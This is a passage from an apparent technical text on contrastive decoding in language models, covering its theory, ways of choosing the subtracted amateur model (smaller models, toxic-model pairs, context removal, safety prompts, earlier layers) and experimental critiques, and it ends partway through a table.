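If the difference in brackets is positive, subtraction raises the right token's score relative to the wrong one's. In *CONCOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this difference directly for models that answer questions about images. They made 2,000 multiple-choice questions, each asking which of five objects appears in a photograph. For such models, the amateur is usually the same model under worse conditions, such as with a distorted image. The table shows four such methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B, which scored 71.1% without subtraction. The second column is the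 share of questions on which subtraction favoured the right object over the average wrong one.

| What weakens the amateur | Right object favoured | Errors corrected / created at λ = 1 | Accuracy at λ = 1 | Accuracy at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted image (VCD) | 41.6% | 62 / 100 | 69.2% | 63.3% |
| Misleading instruction (ICD) | 93.6% | 135 / 8 | 77.5% | 83.2% |
| Altered image features (SID) | 74.7% | 288 / 81 | 81.5% | 77.2% |
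| Altered image features (AvisC) | 98.3% | 255 / 15 | 83.1% | 87.2% |

Raising λ multiplies every adjustment by the same factor, including those in the wrong direction. A higher λ helped the two methods that favoured the right object on more than nine questions in ten, and hurt the other two. A good score at one value of λ can be misleading. SID corrected the most errors at λ = 1, but it also created 81, and its accuracy fell by more than four points at λ = 3.

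An amateur that suits one expert can also fail with another. On InstructBLIP-Vicuna-13B, the misleading instruction favoured the right object on only 5.6% of questions, and accuracy fell from 21.8% to 12.8%. The poor result for distorted images fits a finding in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026). On questions where LLaVA-1.5-7B wrongly answered that an object was present, subtracting the distorted-image version pushed the model further towards "Yes".

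Anyone with labelled questions and access to both models' logits can measure this difference before choosing λ, without generating any text.

### Which biases shrink and which grow

The following model is only an illustration, but it shows what kinds of error subtraction can remove. Take a right token and a tempting wrong one, and split the expert's log-odds for the right token into knowledge K, which favours the right token, a bias B, which favours the wrong one, and individual noise. The amateur has a share a of the expert's knowledge, a share c of its bias, and its own noise:

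expert = K − B + expert's noise

amateur = aK − cB + amateur's noise

Putting these into the formula for contrastive decoding gives

contrast = (1 + λ(1−a)) K − (1 + λ(1−c)) B + (1+λ) × expert's noise − λ × amateur's noise

Suppose K = 1.0 and B = 1.2, so without noise the expert narrowly favours the wrong token. If λ = 0.5 and the amateur has half the expert's knowledge, the result depends on c.

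| Amateur's share of the bias (c) | Knowledge | Bias | Log-odds of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | 1.00 | 1.20 | −0.20 |
| 0 | 1.25 | 1.80 | −0.55 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.50 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.20 | +0.05 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 0.60 | +0.65 |
| 4 | 1.25 | −0.60 | +1.85 |

The bias shrinks relative to knowledge only if c is greater than a. If c equals a, subtraction multiplies knowledge and bias by the same factor. This is equivalent to lowering the temperature, so the top token stays the same.

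When c = 1, the amateur has exactly the expert's bias, and subtraction leaves the absolute size of the bias unchanged. Subtraction still helps here because it increases the knowledge. When c = 0, only the expert has the bias, and subtraction multiplies it by 1+λ. When c exceeds (1+λ)/λ, which is 3 in this example, the bias changes direction.

That reversal is harmless in the last row of the table, but it can cause errors on other questions. Suppose the bias is towards famous cities, and on another question the famous city is the right answer. The expert's knowledge contributes only 0.4 to the log-odds and the bias adds 1.2, for a total of +1.6. With c = 4, subtraction changes this to 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, which slightly favours the wrong answer. A larger λ lowers the limit on c, which is 1.5 at λ = 2.

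The c = 0 row is the most worrying for reliability. A large model may have learned a popular misconception that a small model has not. In the logits, the misconception looks exactly like a fact that only the large model has learned, so subtraction strengthens both.

### Noise and unrelated errors

Subtraction also multiplies the expert's individual noise by 1+λ and adds λ times the amateur's. *EpiCoDe* (Tao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) works out the effect when the amateur's errors are typically k times as large as the expert's. If the two models' errors are perfectly correlated, subtraction multiplies the expert's typical error by 1 − λ(k−1), which is 0.5 when λ = 0.5 and k = 2. If the errors are independent, it multiplies the typical error by √((1+λ)² + λ²k²), or about 1.8 for the same λ and k. At these values, subtraction reduces the error only if the correlation is above 0.75, so it can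 leave the expert worse off even when the two models' errors are fairly similar.

The factor of 1+λ also applies to errors from approximations that save computation. *Decoupled Contrastive Decoding via Expert-Aligned Drafting* (2026) considers speeding up the method with small models that imitate the expert and the amateur. The combined score multiplies any error in the imitated expert's log-probabilities by 1+λ.

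Image generators use the same subtraction, called guidance, and much of the reasoning about shared errors comes from work on them. *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself* (2024) proposes that a weaker version of a model makes broadly the same errors as the original, only larger, so moving away from the weaker version reduces the original's errors. The two versions have to be weak in the same way. *In-situ Autoguidance* (2025) reports that guidance was ineffective when one model was degraded by noisy inputs and the other by dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network.

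Backour, Lukoianov and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance as Variance Matching*, tested whether guidance reduces the model's errors. Such an image generator repeatedly predicts a clean image from a noisy one, so each prediction's error can be measured. For most of the models they tested, no amount of subtraction lowered this error. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the recommended setting, equivalent to λ = 3.5, raised the error at every step, by up to a factor of four. Guidance still improves the finished images, and Backour and colleagues argue that it does so by restoring variation that is lost when a model is trained to predict an average.

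They also found pairs of models trained on different data for which subtracting either one from the other improved standard measures of image quality. Error correction can't easily explain this, because it should work only when the subtracted model has the larger errors. These results show that better output doesn't prove that errors have cancelled. They may not carry over to text, since language models predict a whole distribution rather than an average.

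### Subtraction as a guess at a larger model

*Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding* (Chang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) gives an earlier theory, in which subtraction extrapolates the trend from the amateur model to the expert. The two models usually come from the same family and differ mainly in size. If a token's logit rises from the small model to the large one, it would presumably be higher still in an even larger model.

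Their theorem assumes that each token's logit is a straight-line function of the logarithm of model size. If so, (1+λ) × expert logit − λ × amateur logit is exactly the logit of a hypothetical model of size

expert size × (expert size / amateur size)^λ

To prove this, assume that a logit equals u + v × log(size). Adding the expert's logit with weight 1+λ to the amateur's with weight −λ then gives u + v × [(1+λ) log(expert size) − λ log(amateur size)], and the bracketed term is the logarithm of the size above. With an expert of 6.9 billion parameters and an amateur of 70 million, λ = 0.5 corresponds to a model of nearly 70 billion parameters and λ = 1 to one of about 680 billion.

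Chang and colleagues write the score as the expert's logit minus 1/T times the amateur's logit, where the temperature T must be greater than 1. In the notation used here, λ = 1/(T−1), which goes to infinity as T approaches 1. The original score of Li and colleagues has T = 1, so it corresponds to a model of infinite size and the theorem does not cover it.

The theory explains why people usually take both models from one family. If the amateur's training text mentioned one politician much more often than the expert's did, subtraction would exaggerate that difference as though it came from model size. The theory also fits the illustration with K and B, since extending the line reduces a bias that weakens with model size and increases one that strengthens with it.

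### "Obvious blindness" and a proposed repair

Logits can't follow a straight line everywhere. Chang and colleagues describe a failure they call "obvious blindness", using a question whose clues point to bees. Both models give "Bees" a high probability, but only the expert also gives "Invertebrates" a non-negligible one. The logit for "Invertebrates" therefore rises steeply from the weaker model to the expert, and extending the line makes "Invertebrates" the top answer, although many invertebrates don't fit the clues.

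Suppose both models give "Bees" a probability of 0.6, while the expert gives "Invertebrates" 0.1 and the amateur gives it 0.001. At λ = 0.5, before rescaling, "Bees" stays at 0.6 and "Invertebrates" rises to 0.1 × √100 = 1.0. The mask doesn't prevent this, because 0.1 is above the threshold of 0.06. Obvious blindness may also partly explain why O'Brien and Lewis found small losses on tests of factual recall, where both models give many of the correct answers a high probability.

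Chang and colleagues proposed a replacement called asymptotic probability decoding. It extends the trend in probabilities instead of logits, and it uses models of intermediate size as well:

1. Run a whole family of models on ordinary text and record the probabilities that each gives to the expert's 20 most likely tokens and some random others.
2. For each token, fit a curve that levels off as model size grows. The level it approaches is the estimate for an infinitely large model.
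3. Train the amateur further, so that subtracting it from the expert gives roughly these estimates. A penalty keeps its logits close to their original values.

Steps 2 and 3 happen together in one training run on about a million lines of Wikipedia. Afterwards, the method takes no more compute to run than ordinary contrastive decoding. The table shows the perplexity of the right answers on five tests, where lower is better. The expert is Pythia 6.9B, an open model, and the last column shows a larger model from the same family. Both kinds of subtraction use the best temperature for each test.

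| Test | Pythia 6.9B | Contrastive decoding | Asymptotic version | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 2.26 | 2.24 | 2.13 | 2.19 |
| CommonsenseQA | 8.38 | 6.18 | 5.88 | 8.14 |
| QASC, question and relevant facts | 5.70 | 5.69 | 5.02 | 4.78 |
| QASC, question only | 8.13 | 7.74 | 7.77 | 7.61 |
| ARC | 4.43 | 4.38 | 4.31 | 4.06 |
| SocialIQA | 8.44 | 7.60 | 7.38 | 7.90 |

The two QASC rows are the best evidence for obvious blindness because they use the same questions and differ only in difficulty. When the prompt includes the relevant facts, the questions are easy, and ordinary contrastive decoding gains almost nothing while the asymptotic version gains a lot. Without the facts, the two methods do equally well.

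The CommonsenseQA row is harder to explain as contrastive decoding approximating a larger model. Going from 6.9 to 12 billion parameters hardly changes the perplexity, but contrastive decoding lowers it by a quarter. Accuracy rose only from 65.8% to 67.1%. The weights in Chang and colleagues' version sum to less than 1, which flattens the distribution, so some of the improvement in perplexity may come from making an overconfident model less confident.

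The asymptotic version also made fewer factual errors in longer texts. With one common sampling rule and OPT-6.7B as the expert, the share of named entities not supported by the relevant Wikipedia pages fell from 36.0% to 32.3%. But the share of texts with severe repetition, which contrastive decoding was meant to reduce, rose from 2.5% to 5.2%. No expert in these tests had more than 7 billion parameters, and Chang and colleagues were unsure whether their curves would fit instruction-tuned models.

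*Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, still describes this theory as an initial effort and calls for more theoretical work. Later results also contradict one of the theory's practical conclusions, that a large gap between expert and amateur is better. O'Brien and Lewis's results support that conclusion. With a 65-billion-parameter expert, a 1.5-billion-parameter amateur improved performance on GSM8K, while a 7-billion-parameter amateur reduced it. But Tao and colleagues found the opposite for models fine-tuned on small amounts of data. They tried three earlier versions of each model as the amateur, and the version closest to the expert worked best for all four models on all three tasks. Using the original model, before any fine-tuning, often gave worse results than ordinary fine-tuning alone.

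Tao and colleagues attribute the difference to how similar the models' errors are. Models of different sizes trained on the same large body of text can still make similar mistakes, while brief fine-tuning can change a model's mistakes considerably. In the illustration, a weaker amateur helps by having a smaller share of the expert's knowledge, but it can hurt if it also has a smaller share of the expert's bias. The size of the gap alone therefore doesn't determine whether an amateur is suitable.

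## Choosing what to subtract

The amateur has to make the expert's error more strongly than the expert does, so choosing an amateur starts with a guess about what the expert gets wrong. A smaller model may share the expert's tendency to repeat itself, for example, but it won't help much if the expert ignores a document in its prompt.

### A smaller or less trained model

In their 2022 tests with GPT-2 models, Li and colleagues found that the text improved as the size gap between expert and amateur grew. But an amateur can also be too weak. When the amateur was a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it, the text scored only 0.73 on MAUVE, a measure of similarity to human writing, compared with 0.91 or more in all their main tests. A trigram model makes so many mistakes that few of them match the expert's.

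They also adjusted the amateur's temperature. In their score, dividing the amateur's logits by a temperature τ is the same as multiplying the amateur's weight by 1/τ, so τ = 0.5 doubles the subtraction. At a very high temperature, the amateur's distribution is almost flat, so subtracting it changes almost nothing and the expert's repetitions return.

In 2023, O'Brien and Lewis tried several amateur models with a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model as the expert, using the school maths problems of GSM8K and λ = 0.5.

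| What they subtracted | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.0% |
| A model with 1.5 billion parameters | 56.8% |
| A 7-billion-parameter model after 10% of its training | 57.0% |
| The same model after 23% of its training | 56.8% |
| The same model, fully trained | 49.9% |
| The expert itself, prompted with wrong solutions | 52.0% |

Subtracting the 7-billion-parameter model helped when the model was early in its training but hurt once training was finished. Putting wrong solutions in the prompt helped little, probably because they didn't weaken the expert enough. The expert still scored 41.3% with them, compared with 13.5% with no worked solutions.

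An early checkpoint also worked best in *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025), which compared several kinds of amateur for models of about 100 million parameters. Amateurs weakened by dropout did not consistently match it.

This kind of subtraction makes results worse when the amateur is already right. That may explain the small losses O'Brien and Lewis saw on factual recall, such as a fall from 72.2% to 69.9% on the TriviaQA test. Similarly, Li and colleagues got worse summaries from subtracting a small summarisation model than from subtracting nothing, because the small model's preferred summaries were already good.

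Another problem arises when the two models are trained on different data. Suppose the expert gives "colour" and "color" 50% each, while the amateur, trained mostly on British text, gives them 90% and 10%. At λ = 0.5, the contrast gives "color" 75%, although neither model gives it more than 50%. Subtraction reverses the amateur's skew toward "colour", whether or not that skew is an error.

### A pair of small models

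One way to cancel unwanted differences is to use two small models that differ only in the training of interest. Call the large model P, the small model with the wanted training q, and the small model without it p. The score is

combined logit = P's logit + λ × (q's logit − p's logit)

Raising *e* to the power of both sides and rescaling gives

combined probability of x ∝ P(x) × ( q(x) / p(x) )^λ

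If q is the large model itself, this is ordinary contrastive decoding.

The three-model version of *DExperts* by Liu and colleagues has this form, with the non-toxic model as q and the toxic one as p. Both small models write like internet commenters, so that style largely cancels and the difference in toxicity remains. *DExperts* also tried to make GPT-2's continuations more positive, using one model trained on about 4,000 positive film reviews and another trained on about 4,000 negative ones. On neutral prompts, GPT-2 alone was positive 50% of the time. Subtracting only the negative model raised this to 61%, and also adding the positive model raised it to 94%.

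The method needs an assumption about the large model. Let Q be the model we would get by giving P the wanted training directly. The formula produces Q exactly if, for every token,

log Q(x) − log P(x) = λ × ( log q(x) − log p(x) ) + a constant

Training must change the large model's log-probabilities in the same proportions as the small model's. *UCD* (2025) relaxes this requirement for methods that remove knowledge by letting the size of the change vary within bounds. For instance, if the small models' change is always between 50% and 80% of the large model's, a suitable λ lies between 1/0.8 = 1.25 and 1/0.5 = 2, but no λ can correct a change in the wrong direction.

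### How much carries over to the large model

*Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han et al., 2024) tested the assumption by comparing the combination with a large model given the training directly. In proxy-tuning, q is a small model after further training, p is the same model before it, and λ = 1. The table shows results in percent for Llama 2 models with 7 and 70 billion parameters.

| Task | Tuned 7B | Untuned 70B | Proxy-tuned 70B | Directly tuned 70B |
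|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 82.5 | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| School maths, chat training | 23.0 | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
| Trivia | 55.8 | 45.2 | 62.7 | 63.1 |
| Python functions | 68.9 | 62.0 | 70.7 | 89.2 |
| Data science code | 53.6 | 43.9 | 50.6 | 67.6 |

"Tuning Language Models by Proxy" reports that proxy-tuning closed an average of 88% of the gap between the untuned 70B model and its chat version. The results behind that average range from about half the gap on school maths to more than 100% on a test of truthfulness, where the proxy-tuned model beat the chat version.

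The combination failed most clearly on code. On data science problems, it did worse than the 7B code model alone, which it needs along with two other models. Instruction-following depends heavily on style and format, which seem to carry over well. But a large model apparently learns things from code training that a small one does not, so the small pair can't supply them. The formula also adds q's mistakes at full weight wherever p doesn't make them.

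The small models don't have to come from the large model's family. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) removed the need for a common vocabulary by working in bytes. Llama 3.1 8B combined with a pair of 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models consistently beat both the untuned Llama model alone and the small tuned model alone.

### Toxic text and later events

Work on toxicity now extends to cleaning training data. In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a 3-billion-parameter model rewrite hateful text. At each step, they penalised tokens favoured by a half-billion-parameter model trained on that hateful text. They then trained GPT-2 XL on the rewritten text and measured how often at least one of 25 continuations was toxic.

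| GPT-2 XL trained on | Kinds of hate the toxic model had seen | A kind it had not seen |
|---|---|---|
| Text rewritten with a prompt only | 48% | 38% |
| Text rewritten with a prompt and the penalty | 26% | 29% |

The penalty removed almost half of the toxicity in the first column and about a quarter in the second, as one would expect if subtracting an amateur mainly removes the errors the amateur itself makes. The effect also depended on the size of the rewriting model, and the penalty had almost no effect with a 7-billion-parameter model.

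Their penalty also differs from the formulas above because it subtracts the absolute value of the toxic model's logit for the selected tokens. Adding 5 to all of that model's logits leaves its probabilities unchanged but can change the penalty, so the same settings may have different effects with another toxic model.

A more recent use is to remove knowledge of later events. A model tested on forecasting the 2015 stock market may have read what happened next, so its score can overstate how well it would have done at the time. *DatedGPT* (2026) avoids this by training a new model from scratch on about 100 billion tokens for each cutoff date. In its tests, the instruction-tuned model's predictions had a Sharpe ratio (return relative to risk) of 3.20 when the model had not seen later text and 3.65 when it had.

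Retraining the largest models this way costs too much for most users. Merchant and Levy instead proposed divergence decoding, in which p is trained on the material to forget and q on material to keep. They used two 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 models to steer the 27-billion-parameter version, and asked it which companies a firm might consider buying in the following year. The method significantly reduced how often the model named the company the firm actually bought. With λ = 2, accuracy on the general knowledge test MMLU fell only from 77.9% to 77.6%.

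The test used only 41 deals. Merchant and Levy selected deals that the large model could usually recall and the small model usually could not, because further training changes a small model less if it can already recall the deal. The method may therefore work less well on famous events. Even when the model no longer names a takeover target, its other judgements may still reflect later information.

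Even trigram models worked well for removing passages that the large model had memorised word for word, although they did worse on questions about the content. Li and colleagues found that the same kind of model made a poor amateur. A trigram model trained on a passage reproduces its exact phrases, which is the error to remove in the first case, but it captures little of how a large model drifts off topic. Its logits are also on a different scale from those of a small neural model. Merchant and Levy searched values of λ from 5 to 30 for trigram models and from 0.5 to 1.5 for small neural ones.

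Divergence decoding can fail when the two small models format text differently. Suppose the large model has written "1." and is about to name a company, while one small model predicts a ticker symbol and the other predicts a company name. The difference between the small models' logits at that token then reflects formatting, and adding it to the large model's logits can produce unstable text. Merchant and Levy reduced this problem by training the small models on questions and answers that the large model had written.

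### The same model without the document

A model sometimes ignores a document in its prompt and answers from memory. To isolate the influence of memory, we can run the same model twice, once with the document and once without:

score = (1+λ) × logit with the document − λ × logit without it

*Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han et al., 2024) introduced this method as context-aware decoding and reported a 14.3% gain in factuality scores when LLaMA summarised text. Both runs use the same weights, so differences in training data cannot distort the contrast.

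The method further raises the probability of whatever the document made more likely, including the document's errors. Suppose a model without any document assigns 80% probability to "Canberra" as the capital of Australia. A false document then shifts some of that probability to a wrong answer, but "Canberra" remains the top answer.

| | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the document | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
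| With the false document | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Contrast, λ = 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.04 |

The model's memory had protected it from the false document, and subtraction removed that protection. The arithmetic would be the same if the document were correct and the memory out of date, so context-aware decoding is suitable only when the documents are more reliable than the model's memory. That is a poor assumption for a system that retrieves arbitrary web pages.

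Classifier-free guidance, which began in image generation, applies the same idea to the whole prompt. The amateur is the model without the prompt, so subtracting it strengthens everything the prompt asks for. In *Stay on Topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2023), Sanchez, Fan and colleagues write the strength as γ = 1+λ. People preferred the guided version of the assistant GPT4All in 75% of the study's comparisons. Guidance can also strengthen a false assumption in a question.

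For models that take images or sound, the amateur receives a distorted picture or recording, which is meant to isolate what the model would predict without the image or sound. But as the LLaVA results showed, a distorted image can favour the wrong object more often than the right one.

Weakening can also be more selective. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Posterior Salience Attenuation in Long-Context LLMs with Positional Contrastive Decoding*, leave the text in place but make the amateur attend mainly to nearby words, so that subtraction favours tokens that depend on distant ones. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C3D*, split the context of a reasoning problem into premises, use the logits to estimate how confident the model is with each, and contrast the most confident prediction with the least confident one. This is meant to reduce distraction by irrelevant premises.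 It could backfire when a misleading premise makes the model confident, because the method would then subtract the less confident prediction.

### The same model with a bad prompt

One can also ask the model to misbehave and subtract the result, instead of removing information. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Contrasting Safe and Harmful Distributions*, do this with two learned prompts. One encourages the model to refuse harmful requests and the other to comply with anything. Learning both from 600 pairs of instructions and responses takes a few minutes on a graphics processor and doesn't change the model's weights.

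Their score is the safe logit minus α times the harmful logit, where α sets the strength of the subtraction and is unrelated to the plausibility mask. The weights sum to 1 − α. For α below 1, the score is equivalent to the usual formula with λ = α/(1−α), followed by a temperature of 1/(1−α), which flattens the distribution. At α = 0.5, λ is 1 and the temperature is 2.

Across seven models and five sets of harmful requests, the average share of harmless responses was as follows.

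| Method | Harmless responses |
|---|---|
| Handwritten safe prompt, no subtraction | 71.4% |
| Subtracting the model with no system prompt | 85.4% |
| Subtracting the model with a handwritten harmful prompt | 84.4% |
| Learned safe prompt minus learned harmful prompt | 92.4% |

The last row changes the safe prompt as well as the subtracted one, so the extra gain may not come entirely from subtraction. Models with little safety training benefited most. Vicuna-13B, which already gave harmless responses 92.2% of the time, reached 97.2% with the learned prompts and 97.6% when the amateur had no system prompt.

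A harmful prompt can also make the model's answers more direct or more detailed. If it does, subtracting its distribution will make ordinary answers vaguer. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues guard against this by training both prompts to produce the same normal answers to safe instructions, so that the two distributions mostly match on those instructions.

*Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) uses a bad prompt to remove knowledge of later events from stock forecasts. An automatic search finds an instruction that makes the model recall what happened to a stock, and the method subtracts the resulting logits from those of the normal forecast. It sets λ separately for each company and date, based on how much the model seems to have memorized. This avoids training small models, but it can only remove memorized information that the instruction brings out.

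### The model's own earlier layers

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and normally only the last one feeds the step that produces logits. Applying that step to an earlier layer gives a rough prediction from partway through the computation. DoLa, which Chuang, Xie and colleagues presented in *DoLa* (2023), uses this early prediction as the amateur:

score = log-probability from the last layer − log-probability from an earlier layer

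DoLa limits the candidates with a plausibility mask, as ordinary contrastive decoding does. It targets plausible wrong answers that appear in early layers and that later layers only partly correct. For example, when asked for the capital of Washington State, a model may give "Seattle" a high probability in every layer, while the probability of "Olympia" rises only in the later ones. Subtracting an early layer's prediction from the final layer's therefore favors "Olympia". DoLa raised the scores of LLaMA models by 12 to 17 percentage points on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

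The method needs no second model, but it relies on later layers adding facts rather than mistakes. If the probability of a misconception also rises only in the later layers, subtraction strengthens the misconception too. The method does not improve answers that are already fixed in the early layers.

DoLa's choice of layer adds a further risk, because at each token it picks the candidate layer whose distribution differs most from the final layer's. Under the condition for a gain, a larger divergence between expert and amateur has to be offset by larger errors in the amateur. The most different layer may contain the most uncorrected guesses, or its predictions may simply make the least sense.

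### Several amateurs at once

An expert can have several faults, and a single amateur may not share them all. *Multi-Amateur Contrastive Decoding for Text Generation* (Sen, Dasgupta and Waghela, 2025) proposes two ways to use several amateurs. One averages their penalties, and the other penalises a token only if most amateurs agree on it. The paper reports better fluency, coherence and diversity than with a single amateur, but these results don't show whether factual accuracy improved.

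If we average the amateurs' log-probabilities, the method is the same as subtracting their log pool:

score = (1+λ) × expert logit − λ × average amateur logit

This works best when the amateurs share one fault. Averaging then cancels some of their individual noise and keeps the shared error, which is the part we want to subtract. If only one of three amateurs carries the fault, averaging cuts its penalty to a third, and a majority rule removes the penalty entirely. Separate faults need separate strengths:

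score = (1+λ₁+λ₂) × expert logit − λ₁ × first amateur's logit − λ₂ × second amateur's logit

The cost is that the expert's own noise grows by a factor of 1+λ₁+λ₂.

Subtracting a log pool also turns one amateur's veto of a token into a boost for that token. Suppose two amateurs assign a token a probability of 0.1 and a third assigns it one in a million, perhaps because of a gap in its training data. The log pool of the three is about 0.002. At λ = 0.5, subtracting it makes the token's score before rescaling almost seven times what it would be if all three had assigned 0.1. The linear pool is 0.067, and subtracting that instead raises the score by only about 22%. A designer who can't rule out such gaps should therefore average the amateurs' probabilities before taking the logarithm.

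Adding weaknesses to an amateur doesn't always help either. When O'Brien and Lewis combined their small amateur with the wrong solutions, accuracy on GSM8K was 54.7%, lower than the 56.8% they got with the small amateur alone.

### Matching the amateur to the error

| Suspected error | Amateur most likely to carry it | What may grow instead |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition, drifting off topic, weak reasoning | Smaller model or early checkpoint with the same training data | Misconceptions that only the expert has learned |
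| Toxic language | Small model trained on toxic text, paired with one trained on clean text from the same source | Errors of the clean small model |
| Knowledge of later events | Small model trained on those events, paired with one trained on other material in the same format | Noise from formatting differences |
| Ignoring a supplied document | Same model without the document | Errors in the document |
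| Guessing without using an image or recording | Same model with the input removed or distorted | Errors that the distortion doesn't reproduce |
| Complying with harmful requests | Same model with a harmful prompt | Vagueness, if the harmful prompt also makes answers more detailed |
| Plausible guesses that later layers only partly correct | Same model's earlier layers | Mistakes that arise in the later layers |

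## Testing whether the gain comes from the contrast

A system that subtracts an amateur model's scores from an expert's usually differs from the expert alone in other ways. It may search for a high-scoring text instead of sampling one, it discards unlikely tokens with the plausibility mask, and it may push every answer in the same direction. Any of these can raise a score even if the amateur's probabilities contain nothing useful about the question. Researchers first reported gains from the whole system and tested its parts later.

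### The first claims

In 2022, Li and colleagues showed crowd workers two continuations of the same 32-word prompt and asked which was more coherent and which was more fluent. One came from contrastive decoding and the other from nucleus sampling, which draws each token from the smallest set of top tokens whose combined probability reaches 95%. On average, the workers preferred the contrastive text 2.6 times as often as the nucleus text for coherence and 1.4 times as often for fluency.

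The two texts differed in how tokens were chosen as well as in whether an amateur model was used. The contrastive text came from beam search, which extends several candidate texts at once and keeps those with the highest scores. The other text came from nucleus sampling, which sometimes draws a poor token and drifts off topic. Li and colleagues list search as one of three likely reasons for the gain in coherence.

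The workers never compared contrastive text with greedy decoding, but both methods were scored on an automatic measure of coherence. On news articles with a 13-billion-parameter expert, contrastive decoding scored 0.69, greedy decoding 0.65 and nucleus sampling 0.62, so greedy decoding alone closes nearly half of the gap between nucleus sampling and contrastive decoding. It does so partly by repeating itself, which keeps the text on topic. Its diversity score, which falls when phrases recur, was 0.08, compared with 0.94 for contrastive decoding, so subtraction did reduce repetition here.

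The gain may not require a second model. Su and Xu (2022), in *An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding*, tested contrastive search, which uses one model and penalises tokens whose internal representation closely resembles that of an earlier token. Four graders compared its output with that of contrastive decoding on 150 prompts. They preferred contrastive search in 65% to 68.5% of cases, depending on the kind of text, and contrastive decoding in 29.5% to 33%. Su co-invented contrastive search, so an independent replication would be stronger evidence.

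O'Brien and Lewis made a fairer comparison in 2023. They tested the expert with and without the amateur, using greedy decoding on most tests and ranking given answers by score on a few. The table shows percent accuracy for their 65-billion-parameter expert, with a 1.5-billion-parameter amateur and λ = 0.5.

| Test | Expert alone | With contrast | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 51.0 | 56.8 | +5.8 |
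| ASDiv (school maths) | 67.2 | 71.9 | +4.7 |
| AQuA (algebra) | 33.3 | 36.9 | +3.6 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 84.2 | 87.4 | +3.2 |
| StrategyQA (multi-step questions) | 69.5 | 71.5 | +2.0 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 10.6 | 10.3 | −0.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 77.5 | 77.1 | −0.4 |
| Bare arithmetic | 58.4 | 57.6 | −0.8 |
| SVAMP (school maths) | 69.1 | 67.8 | −1.3 |
| OpenBookQA (science facts) | 60.0 | 57.8 | −2.2 |
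| TriviaQA | 72.2 | 69.9 | −2.3 |

Factual recall declined most. Smaller experts also had larger losses on CommonsenseQA, where the 30-billion-parameter model's score fell from 66.4% to 62.8%. On GSM8K, the gain disappeared when the prompt contained no worked reasoning steps.

The error counts in O'Brien and Lewis's sample of 100 GSM8K answers differ far too little to support their conclusion that the contrast improves reasoning but worsens arithmetic. Arithmetic errors rose from 4 to 8, while missing steps fell from 22 to 20 and misunderstandings from 24 to 21.

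They also ran an early test of the mask alone, setting λ to zero and sampling from the tokens that pass the mask. This helped when they drew one answer per question, but not when they drew many and took the majority answer. The full contrast did improve majority voting, raising accuracy with 20 answers from 68.0% to 74.0%.

Comparing sampled answers can be misleading. In their results, a single sampled answer was right 44.6% of the time without the contrast and 51.1% with it, a difference of 6.5 points, but greedy decoding from the expert alone scored 51.0%. The comparisons with greedy decoding and majority votes are better evidence, and both favour the contrast on GSM8K.

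### A push towards "yes"

The strongest criticism concerns contrastive methods for models that answer questions about images. These methods were meant to stop models from reporting objects that aren't there. Much of the evidence for them came from POPE, a benchmark with questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?", where the right answer is "yes" half the time.

In *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, Yin, Si and Wang tested contrastive methods with greedy decoding. They also created two sham methods that have no amateur and add no information about the image. One adds a request to answer "yes" if possible. The other changes the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" are close.

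The table shows their results in percent for LLaVA-1.5-7B on the easiest set of questions. The last two columns can be calculated from the first two. Because half the objects asked about are present, the share of "yes" answers is the average of the last two columns, and accuracy is 50% plus half the difference between them.

| Method | Accuracy | "Yes" answers | Present objects reported | Absent objects reported |
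|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 87.1 | 39.2 | 76.3 | 2.1 |
| Subtract distorted image (VCD) | 88.6 | 46.4 | 85.0 | 7.8 |
| Subtract altered features (SID) | 87.9 | 42.4 | 80.3 | 4.5 |
| Sham: ask for "yes" | 87.6 | 40.2 | 77.8 | 2.6 |
| Sham: turn close calls into "yes" | 89.6 | 44.2 | 83.8 | 4.6 |

Subtracting the model's output for the distorted image more than tripled the error it was supposed to remove, which was reporting absent objects. Accuracy still rose because LLaVA had been missing many objects that were present. The second sham method was more accurate and reported fewer absent objects.

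On a harder set, drawn from a different collection of images, LLaVA already answered "yes" 54.0% of the time. Subtracting the distorted image raised that to 63.3%, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%.

The amateur's errors explain which way the contrast shifts the expert's answers. With a distorted image, LLaVA answered "yes" to only 28.2% of the easy questions because it no longer detected many of the objects. When asked how many uncut fruits a picture showed, it answered four with the clear image, then three, two and none as the researchers added noise. Subtracting the predictions of a model that misses objects makes the expert report more objects, whether or not they are there.

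### What the mask contributes

Yin and colleagues also examined results from sampling. In one of their examples, LLaVA gives the right answer, "no", a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%, so sampling is wrong 8.8% of the time. With α = 0.1, the mask removes every token below 9.12%, which leaves only "no" and eliminates the error without any subtraction.

They applied the mask alone to questions about images from the GQA collection. These are the accuracies in percent for LLaVA-1.5-7B, from the easiest set of absent objects to the hardest.

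| Method | Random objects | Popular objects | Adversarial objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 83.8 | 77.3 | 75.1 |
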